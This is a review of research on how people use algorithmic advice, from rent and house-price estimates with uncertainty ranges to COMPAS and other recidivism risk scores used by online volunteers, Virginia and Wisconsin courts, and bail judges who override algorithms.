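People who saw a curve gave final estimates that were, on average, $49 closer to the model's figure than those of people who saw none. The effect is small, given that the model's estimates for the three practice apartments ran from $2,644 to $4,800. But it appeared even with the two-humped curve, which showed very little chance that the rent would be near the model's figure, so a rational reader might have picked one of the humps instead. The evidence is limited to final estimates, because the groups did not differ significantly in how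 far people moved.

The 69 participants who had lived in or around Cambridge made first estimates closer to the model's than the other participants did. They then moved less, but both groups finished about equally far from the model's estimates, so local knowledge did not make people resist the model. Participants with a strong background in machine learning moved furthest when they saw the narrow bell curve, as one would hope if they understood it. But only nine of them saw that curve, so this result could easily be chance.

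None of this shows whether the curves helped. The apartments were hypothetical, and McGrath and colleagues treated the model's own figures as the true rents when awarding bonuses, so anyone who copied the model got the second estimate exactly right.

### Telling people why an estimate is uncertain

*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on American house prices, each with 80 online participants. The researchers simulated the advice and gave it as a price range. For example, a house valued at $100,000 with 3% uncertainty had a range of $97,000 to $103,000.

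In the first experiment, the stated uncertainty varied from 3% to 90%. One group was told that it was "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), which comes from chance or from features missing from the records. The other group was told that it was "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic), which comes from having too few similar examples. Only people who passed a comprehension test went on to the main task, where they each priced 12 houses before and after seeing the advice.

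People relied on the advice less as the range widened. When a participant's first guess was outside the range and the uncertainty was close to zero, the estimated weight of advice, measured toward the middle of the range, was about 0.88. When the first guess was already inside the range, the weight was about 0.30. Those participants had less reason to change their guess because it already fit the advice. A wide range is also more likely to contain a person's first guess, so fewer people have a reason to change theirs.

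The stated reason for the uncertainty made no significant difference. Reliance seemed to fall faster when the uncertainty came from gaps in the model's knowledge, but this could have been chance (p = 0.08).

In principle, people should rely less on a model when its uncertainty comes from gaps in its knowledge, but not when it comes from chance in the prices. Treating the two alike did participants no harm here, because of how Holstein and colleagues built the advice. Under both labels, the middle of the range missed the true price by three-quarters of the stated uncertainty, so the advice was off by about 2% at 3% uncertainty and about 68% at 90%. It was therefore sensible to move away from the advice when the range was wide.

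The second experiment presented both kinds of uncertainty together. One group saw a single range, and the other also saw a rating for each kind, from very low to very high. The average weight of advice did not differ significantly between the first group (0.48) and the second (0.45). Within the second group, the average was 0.88 when both ratings were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The median for two very high ratings was 0, so at least half of those responses ignored the advice. The two kinds of uncertainty did not have significantly different effects at any level.

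In an exploratory comparison, people rejected the advice outright more often when they saw a high rating for data uncertainty than when they saw only the combined range. The equivalent result for knowledge uncertainty narrowly missed statistical significance. The extra detail may have made some participants more willing to dismiss an estimate, without helping them tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart.

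These results count against the idea that people rely on scores most where uncertainty is greatest, at least when they are told how uncertain the score is. They may not conflict with the rent experiment, where showing uncertainty brought people closer to the model, because the two studies made different comparisons. McGrath and colleagues compared showing a spread with showing none, while Holstein and colleagues gave everyone a range and compared narrow ones with wide ones. A modest spread may make an adviser look competent, which would fit Gaertig and Simmons's finding about confidence intervals, while a huge one may make the adviser look useless. The widest curves in the rent experiment had a standard deviation of $250, or between 5% and 10% of the model's practice estimates, which is far smaller than a range of plus or minus 90%.

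*On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as house-price estimators and found that their price ranges were consistently too narrow. A buyer who responded to the width of a range as Holstein's participants did would rely too heavily on these ranges. Newer models may do better, but a buyer has no easy way to check.

### A photograph the model lacked

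Experimenters usually withhold information that a real buyer might have. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), for example, participants priced houses in an unnamed American town from a table of facts, without pictures. People who have only that table can add little to the estimate of a model that uses the same facts.

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), online participants estimated the prices of 15 detached houses with help from a model. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used the street, the city, the size of the house and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. All participants saw these facts, and about half also saw a photograph of the outside of each house, which the model did not use. Each participant entered a price,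 saw the model's estimate with a range, and then entered a final price. The analysis covers 101 of the 120 people recruited, after the researchers removed outliers and people who entered prices above the stated maximum.

| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with the model's estimate | $160,095 | $148,009 |

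Without the photograph, people who saw the estimate did about as well as the model, and the $2,985 difference could easily be chance. With the photograph, they beat the model by $15,071, or about 9%, and also beat their own unaided guesses. Researchers seldom observe this result, which is called complementary performance.

Participants could have gained far more. Someone who always chose the closer of the model's estimate and their own first guess would have had an average error of $101,110 with the photograph. Participants captured 45% of that possible improvement, a gain of $27,860 per house. They then lost $12,789 per house in other ways, such as ending further from the truth than both the model and their own first guess, so their net gain was $15,071. Without the photograph, the possible improvement was smaller and they captured 34% of it, a gain of $14,468 per house. They lost $11,483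 of that in the same ways, for a net gain of only $2,985.

The photograph therefore improved people's first guesses where the model was wrong, and it seems to have helped them recognise some of those cases. This supports the view that discretion is valuable when the decider knows something the score leaves out. But extra facts alone aren't enough. In the Manhattan experiments, people with the two-fact formula could see six facts that it ignored, and they still did worse than the formula. Adding those facts to the model hardly improved its accuracy, so there was little in them for a person to use.

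The result may be better than a buyer could expect, for three reasons. The instructions were to adjust the model's prediction as well as possible, which encouraged participants to start from its figure. The prices were asking prices, so the photograph may have helped participants guess what a seller hoped for rather than what a buyer would pay. The model was also crude, with an average error of $163,080 against an average price of $703,120 in the full data set. Zillow reports a median error of 1.83% for homes on the market. Average and median errors are different measures, but a photograph would almost certainly add less to an estimate as accurate as Zillow's.

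### Estimates in the housing market

In these experiments, the price was fixed before anyone saw the model's estimate. In a real sale, the seller and several bidders may all look up the estimate before agreeing on a price, so it can influence the sale price that people later use to judge it.

Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 if nobody had seen an estimate, and a website values it at $430,000. If the estimate leads the seller to ask for more, and the sale price moves a fifth of the way toward it, the house sells for $406,000. The website's error then appears to be $24,000 instead of $30,000. The more people rely on the estimate, the more accurate it looks, so a buyer who checks the website's record before trusting it will think it more accurate than it is.

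Zillow's median error is much lower for homes on the market than for homes off it. This does not show that its estimates influence sale prices, because a listing supplies new information, including the asking price. An estimate that uses the asking price should be closer to the sale price even if no buyer reads it.

A correlation between estimates and sale prices has the same weakness, because a good estimate would match prices even if it didn't influence them. To find an effect, researchers need estimates that change for reasons unrelated to the house, just as the fault in the Allegheny child-welfare tool made scores wrong for reasons unrelated to the families. If sale prices then move in the same direction as the estimates, the estimates probably influenced them.

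Even that would show little about how far each person relied on the estimate. A higher price could come from a seller who asked for more, an agent who advised it, or one eager bidder who believed the website. Sale records don't show which bidders saw the estimate and ignored it. If sellers move their asking prices a fifth of the way toward an estimate on average, every seller may have moved by a fifth, or one in five may have adopted the estimate while the rest ignored it. Separating these cases would require a record of what each person thought the house was worth before seeing the estimate.

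Zillow bought houses to resell, and closed that business in 2021 after finding that it could not forecast prices accurately enough. Its losses on resale don't show how far staff relied on the model, because they could have come from following it too closely or from overriding it badly. To tell which, a researcher would need the model's original estimate for each house, any change that staff made to it, and the eventual sale price, including for houses whose owners turned down Zillow's offer.

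The refused offers matter because sellers know things about their houses that aren't in the model's data. Suppose the company offers the model's figure of $400,000 for each of two houses that look identical in the records. One has a damp basement and is worth $380,000, while the other has a new kitchen and is worth $420,000. The first owner accepts and the second refuses, so the company buys only the overvalued house, even though the model was right on average. Staff who lowered some offers after an inspection might have protected the company, while staff who raised offers to win more houses would have made things worse. We can't tell from total losses which of these the staff did.

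American mortgage lenders also use automated valuations to judge whether a house is worth enough to secure a loan. In 2024, six federal agencies adopted a rule that requires lenders to maintain quality controls on these models, including tests on random samples and protection against manipulated data. The rule deals with the quality of the valuations, so a lender could comply fully even if its staff accepted every figure without question or rejected accurate ones.

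## Volunteers who predict reoffending with a score's help

In the standard experiment on reoffending (recidivism), a paid online volunteer reads a short profile of a real defendant, with details such as age, sex, current charge and earlier convictions, and predicts whether the defendant will commit another crime within two years. The volunteer then sees a score and may change the prediction. In some versions the score appears with the profile, and researchers estimate its influence by comparing the predictions of people who saw it with those of people who didn't.

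### Why so many experiments use COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool owned by Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, it draws on 137 questions for defendants, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. It gives scores from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

ProPublica obtained records on 7,214 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The records include each defendant's COMPAS scores and whether police arrested them again within two years. A researcher can therefore turn a record into a profile, show it to a volunteer and immediately check the volunteer's prediction. But the records contain few of the facts behind the scores, so the profiles are short.

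### Volunteers against COMPAS

In the best-known experiment with these records, volunteers predicted reoffending without seeing a score. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared untrained people's predictions with those of COMPAS. The 400 online workers each judged 50 defendants and were right 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020).

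Neither figure is impressive, given that about 48% of the defendants reoffended and someone who answered "no" every time would have been right about 52% of the time. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two facts about each defendant did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137.

After each answer, the workers learned whether the defendant had reoffended, and the profiles they read contained only a few facts, all of them useful. Judges seldom have either advantage. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 online workers and varied these conditions. They told all the workers how common reoffending was in the group they were judging, but told only some of them the outcome after each case.

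| Outcome to predict | Share who reoffended | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 62% right | 64% right | 65% right |
| Arrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% right | 83% right | 89% right |

Without feedback, people greatly overestimated the risk of violent crime, even though they knew it was rare. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would have been just as accurate. A fairer test is whether people can pick out the riskier defendants.

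Lin and colleagues tested this with two other sets of records, which contained details such as employment and drinking problems. When workers had only a short profile, they ranked people about as well as the existing risk checklist. Adding ten more risk factors improved a statistical model's rankings but hardly improved the workers'. In one set, 9% of people on probation returned to prison. The half that workers considered riskier contained 58% of those who returned, compared with 74% for the checklist's riskier half and 80% for the model's. A random half would be expected to contain 50%.

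*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, argues that the volunteers in Dressel and Farid's experiment probably did well because of how it was designed. Lin's results support that criticism. They also suggest that a score could help people more when a case file contains many relevant facts, because people combine those facts poorly.

Volunteers who are no more accurate than COMPAS could still be useful if they caught its mistakes. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this with Dressel and Farid's data in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*. The participants and COMPAS often judged defendants differently, but combining their predictions did not significantly improve accuracy.

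### How far advice moved predictions

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) let volunteers revise their predictions after seeing a statistical model's advice. The 103 American participants, most of whom reported having served on a jury, judged 50 of the defendants from Dressel and Farid's study. COMPAS's method for calculating scores is not public, so the researchers trained their own model on the Broward County records. They told participants that its predictions were right for 68% of defendants.

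Participants changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions (7.6%) after seeing the model's, and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%. They had already agreed with the model in 3,692 cases. In the other 1,458, they switched to its answer 340 times (23%). That is still low reliance, and it kept their accuracy down, since copying the model every time would have given them 68%.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that the advice had a stronger effect when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend. Their counts suggest another explanation. Before seeing the advice, participants predicted reoffending in 48% of cases, while the model predicted it in 32%, so the model was more lenient in most disagreements. Advice reduced these disagreements by 18%, from 1,149 to 939, and those in which the model was harsher by 26%, from 309 to 229. Relative to the number of disagreements, the harsher advice had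 the larger effect.

The experiment also provides weak evidence against the claim that people rely on scores most when the outcome is uncertain. Participants' answers matched the model's less often for defendants with COMPAS scores near the middle of the scale, where the tool's prediction is least clear. The evidence is weak because participants may have disagreed with the model more often in those cases before they saw its advice.

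In a second study, telling participants the outcome after every case did not significantly change how often they revised their answers, even when the researchers arranged the cases so that the model was mostly right or mostly wrong at first. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In a third study, paying people for correct predictions did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did.

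### More accurate with a score, but worse than the score alone

Green, who later criticised human oversight rules, tested with Chen how well people use a score (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). In June 2018, they asked 554 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. Each worker judged 25 defendants from a pool of 500, giving a probability in steps of 10 percentage points. About half the workers saw only a profile of each defendant, and the rest also saw a score from a machine-learning model that the researchers had trained on records of felony defendants in large American counties from 1990 to 2009.

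Workers earned more for accurate probabilities, under the formula

Reward = 1 − (predicted probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a defendant who missed court or was arrested, and 0 otherwise. The false positive rate below is the share of defendants who did neither but whose predicted risk reached the researchers' 50% threshold.

| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
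|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The score helped, but people would have done better by copying it. Many could also have done better by giving the same answer for every defendant, without reading anything. About 30% of the released defendants in the full records missed court or were arrested. If the 500 in the experiment were similar, a worker who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average worker with the score.

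Green and Chen compared the average predictions of workers with and without the score, and found that the score moved predictions 61% of the way toward its figure. This is much like a weight of advice of 0.61, so it can't be compared directly with the 23% switching rate in the Grgić-Hlača experiment. The workers also saw the score before answering.

The workers were poor judges of when to depart from the score. Those who were more confident in their predictions tended to be less accurate, and workers' ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on their 25 cases. Of the 156 people who described their strategy, the ten who said they followed the score completely had the highest average reward.

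### Black and white defendants with the same score

Green and Chen's model did not use race, but the defendant profiles that workers saw included it. When the score was higher than the average prediction of people who did not see it, workers moved 68% of the way toward the score for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the score was lower, they moved about 60% of the way for both groups.

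The score raised predicted risk slightly more for Black defendants, by an average of 7.5 percentage points compared with 6.3 for white defendants. This difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant, but it was significant in a separate analysis of individual predictions.

Workers also predicted a higher risk than the score more often for Black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Race did not significantly predict these departures once the researchers accounted for other facts. Workers tended to go above the score for people with more arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average. The score already reflected those records, so the workers were in effect counting them twice.

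### Do professionals behave as volunteers do?

No direct comparison of volunteers with judges exists for the Broward County cases. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) also used these records but had no predictions from judges. The closest test comes from Catalonia, where prison staff use a checklist called RisCanvi to assess the risk of violent reoffending.

*A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) reports on the same kind of task, given to 541 online volunteers and 68 specialists between December 2020 and July 2021. Of the specialists, 25 were students or professionals in data science. The other 43 had backgrounds in fields such as criminology, psychology or social work, and 39 of them were professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department. Participants judged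 11 cases that the researchers had made by blending real ones. Most then saw a prediction from a statistical model based on RisCanvi's questions and could revise their own.

Portela and colleagues measured how well people ranked the cases, using the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender is rated riskier than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gives 0.5. The specialists averaged 0.64 before seeing the model's prediction and 0.71 afterwards. Volunteers improved less, and their gains were not always statistically significant. The model alone scored 0.75 on the specialists' cases. Like Green and Chen's volunteers, the specialists improved with the model's help but did not outperform it.

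Among the specialists, those with a background in criminal justice revised 37% of their predictions and data scientists revised 13%, compared with 26% for volunteers. In Logg's experiment, by contrast, national-security professionals heavily discounted advice. Some of the Catalan professionals already used RisCanvi at work, which may have made them more willing to follow the model. But the specialists' first predictions were also further from the model's, so they had more reason to revise, and the percentages don't distinguish between these explanations.

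In focus groups, professionals said they valued the score for double-checking particularly difficult cases. That fits the idea that people rely on scores more when they are uncertain, but the professionals were describing what they think a score is good for, which may differ from how they used it. Even the professionals were not deciding anyone's release in this experiment.

### A parole experiment with fairness explanations

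Volunteers in a newer experiment made a decision as well as a prediction. For *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole. Each made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group. The order of the three conditions varied.

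The researchers adapted profiles from the COMPAS data and added photographs. They balanced the cases so that half the candidates in each racial and sex group had reoffended. They simulated the recommendations and charts, and made the recommendations right half the time. Participants were about 60% accurate in all three conditions. They agreed with the recommendation in 59% of cases without the chart and 57% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed about half the time, so participants gave some weight to recommendations that contained no information.

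Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. They calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black candidates and for white candidates, regardless of which was higher. The gap averaged 26.6 percentage points for people deciding alone, 16.7 with a recommendation and 11.1 with a recommendation and chart.

However, the gap would have shrunk even if nobody's behaviour had changed, because participants made more decisions in each successive condition. If an unbiased person with a 60% chance of being right about any candidate judges four Black and four white candidates, luck alone will usually make them more accurate for one group, and the average gap will be about 27 percentage points. It falls to about 19 points with eight candidates in each group and about 14 with sixteen. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the experiment found no significant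 effect from the unequal numbers of decisions. But their results are so close to what chance would produce that they are little evidence of a reduction in bias.

The average share of parole denials that were correct reportedly rose from 45% without AI to 63% with the chart. The 45% is hard to reconcile with the other results, because if half of the candidates reoffend and people are right 60% of the time, more than half of all their denials must be correct. It may come from averaging over participants who denied parole to very few of their eight candidates.

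### What the volunteers' task leaves out

Volunteers have almost nothing to lose from a bad prediction. In Green and Chen's experiment, each answer was worth at most eight cents. In Grgić-Hlača's third study, people responded to a reward for following the advice but not to a reward for being right, which hints at what real accountability might do. This result fits how Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation that gave them little new information.

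The volunteers also had a smaller caseload than judges do, although they worked faster. Half of Green and Chen's participants finished 25 predictions and two surveys in 12 minutes or less, which is under half a minute per defendant, while Kentucky's bail judges took a few minutes. But a judge may hear such cases for years and learn to save effort by accepting the score, and a single short session would not reveal that habit.

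The volunteers also never meet the defendant. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), their predictions changed when the profile included a photograph and a race label. In one study, they predicted more reoffending from text alone than from profiles with photographs. In another, where an icon marked the missing photograph, they predicted less from text alone. If a photograph can shift predictions in either direction, predictions from a few lines of text are a poor guide to how people judge a defendant who is in the room and can answer questions.

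Real files also contain material that the profiles omit. Lin and colleagues mention pre-sentence reports and statements from lawyers and victims, which may be inconsistent or irrelevant. *Man and machine* makes a similar criticism of laboratory studies, whose participants see only consistent and relevant facts. The extra material might help a judge correct the score, or it might distract the judge. Studies that give volunteers short profiles can't show which is more common.

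Finally, most volunteers only predict reoffending, while experts have to make decisions. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) gives this as a reason why such findings may not carry over to experts. A judge must weigh the risk of releasing a defendant against the harm of detention, including lost liberty and perhaps a lost job. In a later experiment with lay people, the *Disparate Interactions* team found that a score could make participants give risk more weight relative to other aims.

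Suppose a judge would normally detain defendants whose risk is above 50%, but seeing a risk score makes safety seem more important and lowers that threshold to 40%. The judge would now detain a defendant with a 45% risk, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed. An experiment that collects only predictions would not detect this effect.

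## Judges and parole officers who see a risk score

Unlike the online volunteers, judges and parole officers decide what happens to a real person, and the score is one item in a file. Researchers study how much the score changes their decisions and whether they override it in the right cases.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies or sex offences. A nonviolent offender who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. For sex offenders, a score above a cut-off raised the upper end of the sentence range in the state's guidelines. Judges still made the final decision in both kinds of case.

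Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above and just below the risk-score cut-offs, as Albright did in Kentucky. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

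The scores influenced judges, but not very strongly. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. That figure overstates how much they relied on the scores, because they would have kept some of those people out of jail without any score.

Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing how sentences changed after the scores arrived for defendants who had scores and those who didn't. Nonviolent offenders as a group were as likely to be in jail or prison as before. Judges had become harsher with high scorers and more lenient with low scorers, which ought to have reduced crime if the scores helped them lock up the riskiest people. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

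Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less blameworthy. After courts adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it rose by 15 points. A judge who keeps a high-scoring 20-year-old out of prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think that prison would be unjust. If the defendant does reoffend, the case counts as under-reliance, even though the judge may have assessed the risk correctly.

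Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison had made high scorers more likely to reoffend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up. They found instead that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years. Another possibility was that the score predicted poorly. Neither it nor a model that they built themselves could explain even 3% of the variation in reoffending, though both could sort many defendants into higher and lower risk. By that measure reoffending is a very uncertain outcome, and Virginia's judges did not react to the uncertainty by deferring to the score. (A proper test would need a comparison with decisions whose outcomes are easier to predict.)

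The version that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published under the same title also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In its simulations, incarceration would have fallen if judges had strictly followed the recommendations, but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

Virginia's Sentencing Commission hoped the sex offender scores would lead to longer sentences, and the tool could only authorise increases. Yet sex offenders as a group became less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences got shorter, because leniency toward low scorers outweighed the extra severity toward high scorers. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from blame, and Albright interprets the behaviour of Kentucky's bail judges the same way. Many of the Virginia judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed mentioned that a judge suffers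 more for releasing someone who reoffends than for jailing someone who would not have.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

A randomised trial can show what a score does across all cases, whereas comparing people on either side of a cut-off shows only what it does to borderline ones. From the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for each arrested person, but gave it to the decision-maker at the first hearing only if the case number ended in an even digit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) analysed the first year's cases in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They call the decision-maker a judge, but according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*, court commissioners held the hearings. The commissioners did not have to follow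 the PSA.

The PSA is a checklist of nine facts, mostly about past convictions and missed court dates, plus age. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning flag for violent crime. If both scores are 4 or lower and there is no flag, the recommendation is a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return. If there is a flag or a score of 6, the recommendation is cash bail of $1,000 or more. In the remaining cases, it is a smaller amount of cash bail.

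| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

Seeing the PSA made almost no difference to the decisions or to what defendants did afterwards, probably in part because it gave the judge little new information. The judge already had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's record, job or family. Even when the judge didn't see the PSA, decisions were harsher for defendants with high scores.

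*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the same trial to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. When the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA's recommendation tended to be harsher, whether or not the judge had seen it. In 20.7% of the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the judge asked only for a signature but the PSA would have recommended cash.

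Whether the judge should have followed the recommendations depends on how much worse a new crime or missed hearing is than jailing someone unnecessarily. Imai and colleagues calculate that unless it is much worse, the recommendations may be too severe. If the two errors are about equally bad, the judge was right to be reluctant to follow them.

### A tool that Pennsylvania's judges ignored

In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's Sentencing Commission to develop a risk tool for sentencing, and the courts began using it in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 judges. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and described it in terms such as "useless", "boring" and "a waste of time". The Commission's early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

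The tool adds up points for age, gender, previous convictions and a few other facts, to a maximum of 18. Between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public comments, nearly all hostile and many of them about racial bias, and it removed the most controversial features one by one. An earlier version showed judges the defendant's score and how it compared with other people's. The final version shows them only a small box that reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between, so a judge can't tell from the box alone whether the defendant is a low risk or a high one.

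The box is meant to prompt the judge to order a pre-sentence report, which describes the defendant's background. Judges' habits in ordering these reports vary widely between counties, and a judge who orders one for nearly everybody, or hardly anybody, has little use for a prompt. Pruss blames the tool's failure on these habits, on the changes the Commission made under pressure, and on poor communication with judges about what the tool was for.

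A general distrust of algorithms can't explain this, because even strong supporters of risk scores criticised the tool. Pruss interviewed only 17% of the 86 judges she approached, but she thinks those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, so a lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

Judges who rely little on a risk score do no harm if they override it when it is wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges do this, using 37,855 bail decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

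The judges saw scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, both calculated from a points checklist. The algorithm recommended detention when the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, so it influenced judges' decisions. But judges still released 54% of the defendants the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

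A judge can override the algorithm because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she disagrees about which people are risky. Only the second kind of override tests her ability to predict. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by comparing each judge's decisions with those the algorithm would make if it released the same share of defendants.

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 126 (18%) offend or miss court. If the court had instead released the 700 with the lowest risk scores, 105 (15%) would have done so. Both methods release the same number of people, so the 21 additional people who offend or miss court under the judge are there because she is worse at identifying risky defendants, not because she is more lenient.

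Now suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 840 people, and a stricter judge releases only the 700 with the lowest scores. She overrides it 140 times, but 105 of her 700 fail, the same number as if the algorithm had picked the 700. Her overrides reflect a preference for detaining more people, and the comparison correctly shows no difference in skill.

### Finding outcomes for people in jail

The first judge's 126 failures are in the court records, but the algorithm's 105 are not, because of the problem of selective outcomes. She detained, say, 140 of the 700 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody saw how those 140 would have behaved.

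Other judges' decisions can fill the gap. In this city the rota largely determines who hears a case, so judges who work the same shifts get similar defendants. Among defendants whose scores are in the lowest 70%, one judge releases 80%, and 13% of those released fail. Another releases 90%, and 14% fail. Extending the line through these two results to an imaginary judge who releases the whole group gives a failure rate of 15%, or 105 of the 700 defendants. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges, and repeated this at a range of cut-offs to match the judges' different release rates.

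The last step, from 90% to 100%, is an extrapolation, but usually a short one because some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. As a check, the researchers stopped the line at the most lenient judge and made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the comparison between judges, making these assumptions about every detained defendant would show only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse.

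*Triage Score* (2026) handles the missing outcomes differently. It draws on a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, where the researchers could see all the information available to judges. If a released defendant and a detained one looked the same to the judge, the released defendant's outcome can stand in for what the detained one would have done if released. *Triage Score* also cautions that someone a judge decides to release may still stay in jail because the arrest broke the terms of their release in an earlier case.

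### Overrides that raised misconduct

Angelova and colleagues found that the judges' overrides increased misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points at the same release rates, or about 300 extra offences a year. They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% better, and report the same split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

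The algorithm was relatively simple. A machine-learning model trained on the same facts had a misconduct rate a further 0.4 points lower, and the share of judges who did worse than the model rose to 95%.

Sixty-nine percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if every defendant had been released. Taken literally, these figures mean that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested, so judges were jailing some of the lowest-risk defendants in the city.

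That conclusion is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7% has a standard error of 1 point, so the true rate could easily be above 15.9%, and the 69% has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% has a standard error of about 6 points, so there is little doubt that most judges did worse than the algorithm, and the share who did better could be close to zero.

The differences between judges seem to be real, because they persist more than luck alone would explain. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the earlier cases led to a prediction of a misconduct rate 1 point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later cases was, on average, 0.69 points above it.

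### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best 10%, so the researchers put judges in a "high-skill" group if the probability that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Some members of that group may be slightly worse than the algorithm, but the group's average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's. The other judges' rate was 3.5 points above the algorithm's.

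High-skill judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, political party or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, the only significant difference in background.

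Since both groups treated the facts in the checklist alike, Angelova and colleagues infer that the groups differed in how they used other information. To test this, they trained a model for each group to imitate its decisions using only the checklist's facts. The two models had nearly identical misconduct rates. The high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else the judges considered helped the first group and hurt the second.

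Most of that other information was on paper, and judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact is a strong predictor of risk. They were easier on people charged with violence against an adult and on people with an aggravating factor, such as a pretrial officer's warning that they posed a threat, although those facts do predict misconduct. But the facts that the researchers could code predict only about 1 point of the low-skill judges' 3.5-point excess, and the rest remains unexplained.

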